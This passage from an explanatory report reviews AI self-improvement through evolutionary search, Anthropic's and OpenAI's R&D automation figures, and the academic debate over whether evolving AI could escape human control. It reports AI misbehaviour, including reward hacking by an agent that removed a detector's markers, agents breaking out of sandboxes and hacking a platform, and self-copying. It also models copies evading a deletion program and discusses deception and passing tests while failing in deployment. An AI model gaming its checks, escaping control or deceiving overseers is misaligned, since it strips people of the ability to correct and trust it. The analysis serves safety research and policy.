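The system can also keep the population varied. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions island models, in which groups of programs evolve separately, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind.

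Google has used the results in its data centres, its chips and the training of Gemini. The table combines Google's own measurements from the 2025 announcement and a later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | 2025 | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power on average |
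| A matrix multiplication routine used in Gemini | 2025 | Routine 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention, another routine used in language models | 2025 | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory | 2026 | Two days of search replaced months of human work |
| Spanner, Google's database system | 2026 | 20% less extra writing to storage |

By 2026, Google was also regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs, the chips it trains AI on. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

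AlphaEvolve has also improved a learning procedure. Google DeepMind gave it a minimal program that uses gradients to search for ways to multiply matrices. In 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimizer, starting weights and loss function. The resulting procedure found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. The improved procedure is the same kind of result as Lion or DQNReg, though its purpose is much narrower.

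The Gemini result matters more for self-improvement because Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's mutations. A better Gemini could propose better changes, including changes to its own training. AIDE² also improved the kind of agent that can run a search, but its gains were on benchmarks. By contrast, one of the largest AI developers is using AlphaEvolve's changes.

However, the gain is small and has little room to grow. If the routine does 23% more work in the same time, it now takes 81% as long as before. This 19% saving shortened training by 1%, so the routine must have taken up about 5% of the training time. Even if it took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter. Further savings have to come from other parts of the process. If each round of search cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds.

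Shortening a three-month training run by about a day doesn't make Gemini any better at proposing changes. Google could use that day to train the model a little longer, which would make it very slightly better at proposing changes in the next round of search.

Outside Google, AlphaEvolve has sometimes had larger effects. Google DeepMind's update reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had probably already removed most of the waste from Gemini's training, so there was less left to find. A self-improving system would also have less left to find after its first few rounds.

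### What people still did

People start each AlphaEvolve search by describing the problem and supplying an initial program. They typically also supply the evaluator, which serves as the fitness function, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

Writing these instructions can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and working out which rewards led to valid solutions. Krcah had the same difficulty with his jumping creatures. But Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems in a matter of hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of the problems and improved on it in 20%.

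People also control what happens after a search. Engineers add the improved routines to Google's software, and a proposed chip change must pass a separate check that the circuit still calculates correctly. Google DeepMind considers it an advantage that AlphaEvolve's code is readable, because engineers can inspect and debug it. People decide when to train the next Gemini and what to train it on.

AlphaEvolve is recursive in the limited sense that it can improve the model that writes its mutations, but only through a training process that people run. In Google DeepMind's account, AlphaEvolve doesn't choose its own problems or rewrite its evaluator.

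### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index rates tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

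In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as identifying a problem, then developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

Claude produced these ratings. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages from July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in a task, the evaluator may well overrate it too. The rise since February is too large for a slight bias to explain,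 but the exact figure of 26% is less reliable.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

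Over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of these agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

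Neither company claims that its research has sped up in proportion to these figures. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By then, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic has reported that its engineers added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

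A formula called Amdahl's law explains how so much automation can produce so little acceleration. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

If AI doubled the speed of 90% of the work, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. If it did 26% of the work instantly and did not help with the rest, the whole would go 1.35 times as fast. In both cases, the work that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain. Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

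Anthropic has automated much of the monitoring of its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated checks flag around 100,000 records of their activity each week, and people look at about 50 of these.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmark scores, the other main source of evidence, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated.

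### How little of this is known to be evolutionary

OpenAI classifies its agents' work by phase, such as designing, building and analysing, but doesn't separate out work that searches by variation and selection. The published accounts of Anthropic's index don't either. Both companies mostly describe people giving tasks to coding agents. A researcher who asks four agents for a solution and keeps the best one is selecting among variants, but this becomes evolutionary search only if the next attempts start from that solution.

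In one small public example, the researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months cutting a small language model's training time to just over two hours. He then gave the job to an AI agent called Autoresearch and, by his account, did not intervene. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that the agent cut the time to 108 minutes in two days and to 99 minutes in another five. It found better starting values and widened the stretch of text the model could attend to, neither of which Karpathy considers novel. The agent's progress slowed from at least 6 minutes saved per day to less than 2.

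In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the environments their developers had permitted, but neither OpenAI's account nor the press reports cited here attribute this to evolutionary self-modification.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate how strong the feedback is. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. This corresponds to an exponent *r* above 1 in the growth model of the theory section. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

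return to research × research gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The "points" are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. For the last number they use 6.5, the number of points a model gains when its training computation grows by a factor of about 2.7. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing. The condition then becomes 1 × *u* × 6.5 > 1, where *u* is the proportional increase in research productivity per point. It holds if *u* is at least 15%.

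Nobody has measured *u* directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4, each point adds about 9%, well below 15%. At 15% per point, Anthropic's researchers would have become more than nine times as productive.

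For example, if we treat AlphaEvolve's 1% as a 1% improvement in algorithms, it is worth about 0.065 points. At 9% per point, research becomes about 0.59% more productive, which eventually improves the algorithms by another 0.59%. The next two rounds add 0.34% and 0.2%, and the total approaches 2.4%. The feedback more than doubles the original gain but then fades, like the disturbance in Turing's subcritical pile.

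The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else changes, this lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If research became only twice as productive over the same 16 points, the gain was about 4.4% per point, below both thresholds.

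An average over 16 points can also hide a recent acceleration. If the whole doubling came in the last four points, each of those added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper's two METR authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

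Even a self-sustaining acceleration might soon stop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a routine already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as the speed of a routine, and less with designing new kinds of model. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini was easy to check in this way, so it may be a poor guide to how much evolutionary search could add elsewhere. Progress may also require more computing power, in which case better algorithms alone would eventually stop helping, however quickly AI found them.

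### What researchers think is missing

In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) asked several researchers what stands in the way of self-improving AI. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Avida experiments, thinks every obstacle has a solution that only needs refining. He compares self-improving AI to image generation a decade ago, shortly before the pictures became realistic. He puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has a financial interest in the forecast because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such an AI and says it will draw on the principles of evolution.

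Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, is less confident. He points out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, whereas a truly self-learning system would break a general goal into smaller tasks by itself. He considers verification the larger gap, because an AI that cannot tell whether its change is an improvement may get stuck after one round. AlphaEvolve fits this description, since people choose its problems and it works best where a program can score the answer.

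Schmidhuber expects AI to overcome these barriers. He thinks the real leap will come when robots can operate the machines and tools that only people can use now, because they could then build more robots. That would remove a limit that software changes cannot, because chips and data centres have to be physically built. Until then, as the *Hindustan Times* article notes, research has to share a limited supply of computing with paying customers.

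Other researchers doubt that the loop will run smoothly even if AI can do each step. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing to a problem increases repetition and waste. Search has similar diminishing returns in Lo and Zhao's model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Associated Press article *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that attempts to have models improve new AI systems have so far brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. In the same article, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that companies are now much closer to such leaps, citing Anthropic's figures.

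## The argument over whether such evolution would escape human control

People owned the computers in all the experiments described so far, and in nearly all of them people also decided what counted as success. The published argument is over whether people will keep this control, and whether that would be enough to keep AI safe.

### Competition as selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armies selects AI systems in much the way that nature selects organisms. He uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

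- Individuals vary.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread more than others.

AI products meet all three conditions, none of which requires genes. Companies offer many models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that sell badly. Traits also spread when companies imitate their rivals, even if no one copies a file. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure and lost its users, and Microsoft's next browser used the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

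The worrying part of the argument is that selfish systems may spread. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Suppose one company instructs its AI agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents can use some illegal methods as well as all the legal ones, so they will tend to get better results. If customers care only about results, its agents will spread and competitors will copy them.

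How quickly this happens depends on how often a new generation appears. If the less scrupulous agents start with 1% of the market and gain 2% on their rivals in each generation, they need about 232 generations to reach half the market. That takes 58 years if a new generation appears every three months, which gives lawmakers plenty of time to react, but less than ten days if one appears every hour. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, and imagines systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

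He also expects competition to weaken human supervision. People check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake, the checks seem like a waste of money. Companies then give their agents vaguer goals, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire, because companies that refuse fall behind. A few responsible developers cannot prevent this if others build less altruistic systems that outcompete theirs. Hendrycks calls the scenario speculative and says that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition driving it.

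### Dogs, cats and airlines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions hold no matter who does the selecting, so they aren't enough to predict whether the result will be selfish. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes natural selection in this broad sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

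Boudry and Friederich consider a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI qualifies fully, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. A domesticated animal that regains control of its reproduction has "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing in this state for many generations could be a grave danger. They also warn that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

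In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) object to the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control, arguing that these species arose from more varied interactions with people. If they are right, control over breeding may explain less of dogs' tameness than the analogy suggests.

Boudry and Friederich respond to the point about competition by citing the history of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, while a general AI system has countless uses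 and its workings are largely opaque. But they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness.

The aviation example works because plane crashes are public and everyone knows whose plane it was. Buyers cannot reward a quality they do not see, and breeders select for what they measure, which may differ from what they want. In Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment, people set the score and controlled all the copying, yet refusals of harmful requests, which the score did not measure, fell sharply.

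### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* in April 2026. According to its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, AI is evolvable if its components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, an open environment drives selection and human control erodes. Müller and colleagues warn in the abstract that selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems, as it produced parasites in Tierra. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between the two scenarios useful but too vague to regulate by.

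Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a more cautious claim than Hendrycks. They think that AI is getting close to an ecosystem scenario, but they accept, as Open Forum notes, that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely. Boudry responded in his essay on the sorcerer's apprentice, and *PNAS* printed a condensed version as a commentary. The three defended their position in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?*

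#### Who sets the tests

The April paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, because its agents improve the coding ability they use to modify themselves. Boudry replies that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores on two human-made benchmarks, and that no agent reproduces outside the laboratory.

He is right about this system. His reply also applies to the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where the evaluators evolve too, because human decisions or objective answers still determine which evaluators survive. But setting a test does not guarantee control of the outcome. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, people had set the test and controlled all reproduction, yet an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that its detector relied on.

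#### Many breeders

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained values for anyone to copy and change. In passages that Boudry quotes, the April paper argues that users, hobbyists and competitors shape which of these models spread, so the process resembles ecology more than animal breeding. A company may select a model for docility, but a social media platform may then select the same model for holding people's attention, and criminals may select it for attacking computers.

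Boudry answers that selection by many separate people still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners also bred animals without a central programme, each choosing according to personal taste. He thinks such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. A model that criminals have tuned for fraud does harm because of what the criminals want.

Varied preferences offer this protection only where they differ. Suppose a thousand breeders each have their own taste, but all slightly prefer models that keep running without interruption. Their individual tastes would largely cancel out across the population, while the shared preference would consistently favour such models. This could produce models that are hard to shut down, even though no breeder wanted that. Decentralised breeding also makes mistakes harder to undo. Once thousands of people have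 downloaded a faulty model, nobody can recall it the way a company can withdraw one from its own servers.

#### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for larger stalks, traits that don't help an organism escape. The April paper argues that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely by being cleverer than them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but that selection for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and more likely to escape.

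Boudry replies that greater ability does not make an AI want to escape. Chess programs now far surpass any grandmaster and are as easy to switch off as ever. In his view, a drive for self-preservation appears only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it. Others argue that nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on, a view known as instrumental convergence. Boudry objects that this view rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, the version of his essay published in the magazine Quillette.

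The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves. Making it a thousand times stronger would not help it break into a server. A general coding agent becomes more capable of breaking into servers as it gets better at programming.

Boudry's distinction between ability and motive is sound, but both affect the risk. If one agent in 1,000 tries to leave its test environment and one attempt in a million succeeds, each agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping. If greater ability raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to one in 100,000, even though agents try to leave no more often. An agent can also try to leave without an evolved drive to do so. A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

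#### Deception

The April paper says that AI models already show deceptive competence and that hidden triggers can survive ordinary safety measures, so the people selecting systems cannot tell which are safe. Boudry thinks most of this deception is only apparent, because a language model continues the text it receives and so, in a story about a rogue AI, will write what a rogue AI would say. He adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, which puts deception at a disadvantage.

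Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI agent leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that the agent could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself with heritable variation. Boudry answers that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, as when a moth's markings fool a bird. In his view, a deployed language model gains no comparable benefit, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

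The distinction hardly matters to somebody who has to decide whether a model is safe, and Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. Retraining removes only the deception that developers detect. Boudry and Friederich doubt that deceptive traits could build up over generations without prompting effective countermeasures. But Ofria's digital organisms did something similar, getting past two versions of his test before the third stopped them.

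### The escape argument in numbers

The April paper's strongest evolutionary argument is that imperfect control selects for AI that can escape it. In a passage Boudry quotes, the paper compares such control to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees that attempts to wipe out feral AI would have this effect.

Suppose a million copies of an AI agent are spreading on the internet, and defenders run a program that finds and deletes 99% of ordinary copies in each round. One copy in 10,000 has a trait that lowers its chance of deletion to 50%. The trait might simply be that the agent saves itself under a file name the program does not look for. Between rounds, the survivors multiply until there are a million again, and copies of an agent with the trait inherit it.

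The deletion program starts with 100 carriers and 999,900 ordinary copies. It leaves 50 carriers and 9,999 ordinary copies, so carriers now make up 0.5% of the population instead of 0.01%. Each round multiplies the ratio of carriers to ordinary copies by 0.50 / 0.01, or 50. After *n* rounds the ratio is

50<sup>*n*</sup> / 9,999

| Round | Carriers at the start | Surviving carriers | Surviving ordinary copies | Share of all copies deleted | Carriers among survivors |
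|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 9,999 | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4,976 | 2,488 | 9,950 | 98.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 200,016 | 100,008 | 8,000 | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 925,933 | 462,967 | 741 | 53.6% | 99.8% |

The defenders get little warning. After two rounds, their program still deletes nearly 99% of all copies, although a fifth of the survivors already have the trait. After four rounds, it deletes barely half.

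The calculation depends on three conditions, and it fails if any one of them is absent:

- **Copying without permission.** If the survivors cannot multiply, the 100 carriers dwindle to 50, then 25, then about 12, and after eight rounds there is probably none left. They still make up 93% of the survivors after three rounds, but by then only 13 or 14 copies exist.
- **Heredity.** If new copies do not inherit the trait and one in 10,000 has it by chance, every round begins with about 100 carriers and the program keeps deleting 99% of all copies.
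- **Incomplete deletion.** If the program deletes every copy, including the carriers, nothing remains to multiply.

Unlike the experiments in earlier sections, this case involves copying without permission. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay written from a biologist's point of view, argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help, and that recursive self-improvement is not replication. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and a 2026 study in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

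Heredity is easy for software, because a copied file is normally identical to the original. But natural selection also needs variation, since identical copies have no advantage over one another to pass on. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without mutating, which makes them at best a marginal case of natural selection. An agent that copied itself and also rewrote its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do, would produce that variation.

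Complete deletion becomes harder as the number of copies grows. *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* cites a US guideline under which engineered organisms are acceptably safe if fewer than one cell in 100 million escapes. If a deletion program missed one AI copy in 100 million, deleting a million copies would leave a survivor about once in 100 attempts, and deleting ten billion would leave about 100 survivors each time.

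Resistance often makes carriers multiply less, but a moderate reduction only delays the outcome. If carriers multiply half as much as ordinary copies between rounds, the ratio of carriers to ordinary copies grows 25-fold per round instead of 50-fold. Carriers then make up 61% of the population after three rounds and 98% after four.

The result in this example depends heavily on some copies having the trait at the start. If only one copy in ten million had it, a population of a million would probably contain none. Selection can spread an existing trait in a few rounds, but building a complicated new one takes far longer, so Boudry talks of thousands or millions of generations. Szathmáry's institute, in its release, expects AI to shorten that time because it could improve its own functions by design. The trait that spreads in this example is resistance to one deletion program, which doesn't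 make the copies more intelligent or hostile.

#### Malware and the arms race

Boudry disagrees about the consequences. The defenders in the example never change their program, but he expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software. Some viruses mutate their own code, and a new one may spread for a while, but defenders respond long before it has infected every computer. This has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. If the defenders in the example learned after two rounds to delete 99% of carriers too, the carriers would lose their advantage and stay at 20% of the population, which would again be easy to reduce.

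Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He acknowledges one exception, the large animals that human hunters wiped out, but thinks feral AI would face stronger opposition because people would have domesticated AI on their side. In his view, only an AI that improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond could win permanently.

Malware has never won its arms race with defenders, but self-modifying AI might not follow the same pattern. People write most new viruses, so defenders have mostly competed with other people, at a human pace. The exception Boudry mentions, in which one side is much more intelligent than the other, is also the case closest to what people fear from AI.

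However, serious harm may not require intelligence. The release from Szathmáry's institute cites rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. It also argues that AI and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually take some that people need. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving physical robots could do significant harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

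### Acting before the evidence is in

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues say he misunderstood the comparison. They meant that people knew all conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, and thinks feral AI will be equally hard to predict.

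Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Since the range of expert opinion on AI includes the possible collapse of society, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in that range.

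Boudry thinks the principle has a poor record because it neglects the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Some countries also suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he leaves room for a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks.

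The wording that Müller and colleagues quote is milder than the conclusion they draw from it. It calls for cost-effective measures, so somebody still has to weigh costs, and it does not require basing the decision on the worst case. But this matters less for policy than one might expect from the length of the dispute, because Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Judging AI by what it does

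The reply's best argument concerns the breeder scenario, in which the AI remains under human control. Müller and colleagues say that tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic": testers will observe what a system does without understanding how it works. Such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

Suppose a system fails dangerously in one task out of 100,000. In 10,000 test tasks, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 9.5%. Testers would need around 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If a million copies then each perform ten tasks a day, they will produce about 100 failures daily. This calculation assumes that test tasks resemble real ones, and a system that behaves differently when tested could pass any number of tests.

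Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that all breeding was like this until recently. People bred dogs for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. In their joint paper, he and Friederich mention that breeders once accidentally produced poisonous potato varieties.

The potato example shows the limits of his answer. A breeder who discovers that a potato is poisonous can stop planting it, and only the people who ate it are harmed. Trial and error works well when people can notice the errors and survive them. It is much less reassuring if a single failure could be irreversible, or if a million copies of a system have the same fault.

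### Improvement that outruns checking

People can also lose control of a system that never leaves its server and that they could switch off at any time. If it changes faster than they can examine it, they no longer know what they are choosing to keep. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. It classes this help as selfish behaviour by the AI because it reduces human control, even though people asked for it.

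Speed makes a large difference to how soon a search is likely to let a serious flaw through. Suppose each change the search keeps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw that its tests miss. After 693 changes, there is a 50% chance that at least one flaw has got through. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, and at that rate 693 changes would take more than two years. At the thousand modifications an hour that Hendrycks imagines, they would take 42 minutes.

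The experiments in earlier sections were much closer to the slow case, and a programmer could have read all seven of AIDE²'s accepted rewrites. But a language model can write a lot in a few rounds. The best group-evolved agent, for example, gained thousands of lines of code.

Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI improving itself recursively would plan its successors with foresight, so the process would be no more blind than selective breeding by humans. This may be a good reason not to expect selfishness to evolve, but it does not show that people would stay in control, because the foresight would be the AI's. They acknowledge that their argument does not rule out other catastrophes.

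As long as people run the computers, they can require approval for every change, but this slows the search. If each new version takes an hour to produce and a day to review, waiting for the reviews makes the process 25 times slower, and a competitor who skips them can improve its AI faster. Hendrycks's argument about competition therefore applies here even if his argument about selfishness is wrong. Airlines accept comparable delays because regulators impose them on every airline.

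So far, the clearest sign that checking is falling behind is the human review bottleneck at Anthropic, not anything in the evolutionary experiments.

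## Proposed controls and the evidence for them

Evolution needs copying, heredity, variation and selection, so people could control a self-modifying AI by restricting any one of these. Researchers have proposed restrictions on all four but have tested few of them. The best evidence comes from an experiment on selection, which measured whether repeated safety tests keep unsafe programs from running.

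### Copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep complete, central control over the replication of AI. Such control would prevent an ecosystem scenario if it worked, but it is only a proposal so far.

A company already has this control over a model that runs only on its own servers, but it is hard to see how anyone could have it over a model whose weights are public. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model in the Huxley-Gödel Machine comparison, has about 35 billion parameters, which take up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them in less than ten minutes.

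Central control would therefore have to begin before a model is published, so it would come too late for models already public. It would also end the open release of new models. That would hurt safety researchers, among others, because many of them retrain open models to study how models lose their safeguards.

A narrower rule would restrict what agents can do instead of who has the file. Rana and Singh propose that developers release a high-impact agent only if it cannot acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. The agent would also have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance, under conditions unlike those it was trained for. Such a rule would limit most agents very little, since a coding assistant, for example, has no need to rent its own servers. It would be more restrictive for an agent that manages a website and has to add servers when traffic rises.

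### Heredity

Rana and Singh argue that regulators should also ask whether a system can become a lineage, since most current rules look at what a model can do and what people intend to use it for. They would assess five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
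- Rewards, benchmarks, sales, user engagement or the evasion of controls favour some variants over others.
- The system can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's workflows.

The middle three properties are present in any genetic algorithm, including one that tunes two numbers on a laptop, so it is mainly the first and last that distinguish a dangerous search from a harmless one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has heredity, variation and selection, but its agents reproduce only when the search program copies them. Rana and Singh do not explain how to score the properties or how much of each is too much.

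They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. This follows from Müller and colleagues' suggestion that adapters, fine-tuned versions and merged models are a kind of genetic material. If a faulty variant has three offspring, each of those has three more, and so on, it has 363 descendants after five generations. Complete records let a developer find and withdraw those 363 instead of having to suspect every variant in use. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is a small example of such records.

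Signed and revocable variants would make such a withdrawal enforceable. The developer attaches a digital signature to each approved version, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. Computers that check signatures refuse to run an altered version or one whose approval the developer has revoked, but operators have to choose to check. The search slows down if a person has to approve each signature. If a system signs every change automatically, the signature proves only where a variant came from. Rana and Singh present no data on any of these measures.

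### Variation

Developers can also limit which parts of itself a system may edit. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding agent may propose new skills but may not change its security tests or give itself more permissions. Gong and colleagues also propose checking where information came from before it enters the agent's permanent memory. Both limits have to be enforced outside the components they restrict, or the agent could remove them.

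An earlier experiment, designed to measure recursion rather than safety, gives some idea of how much restricting self-modification would reduce performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench when the first agent made every edit. A ban on editing the security tests should lower the score much less, but the experiment did not include one.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested a limit on changes to a model's weights. They first let three small open models, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, train themselves for 500 steps without the limit. One of the two training methods was Absolute-Zero, which Shao and colleagues had studied. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests before this training and about 70–75% after it.

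The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals. They used an auxiliary network called a transcoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that less than 2% of the features caused most of the safe behaviour. During training they penalised changes to these features:
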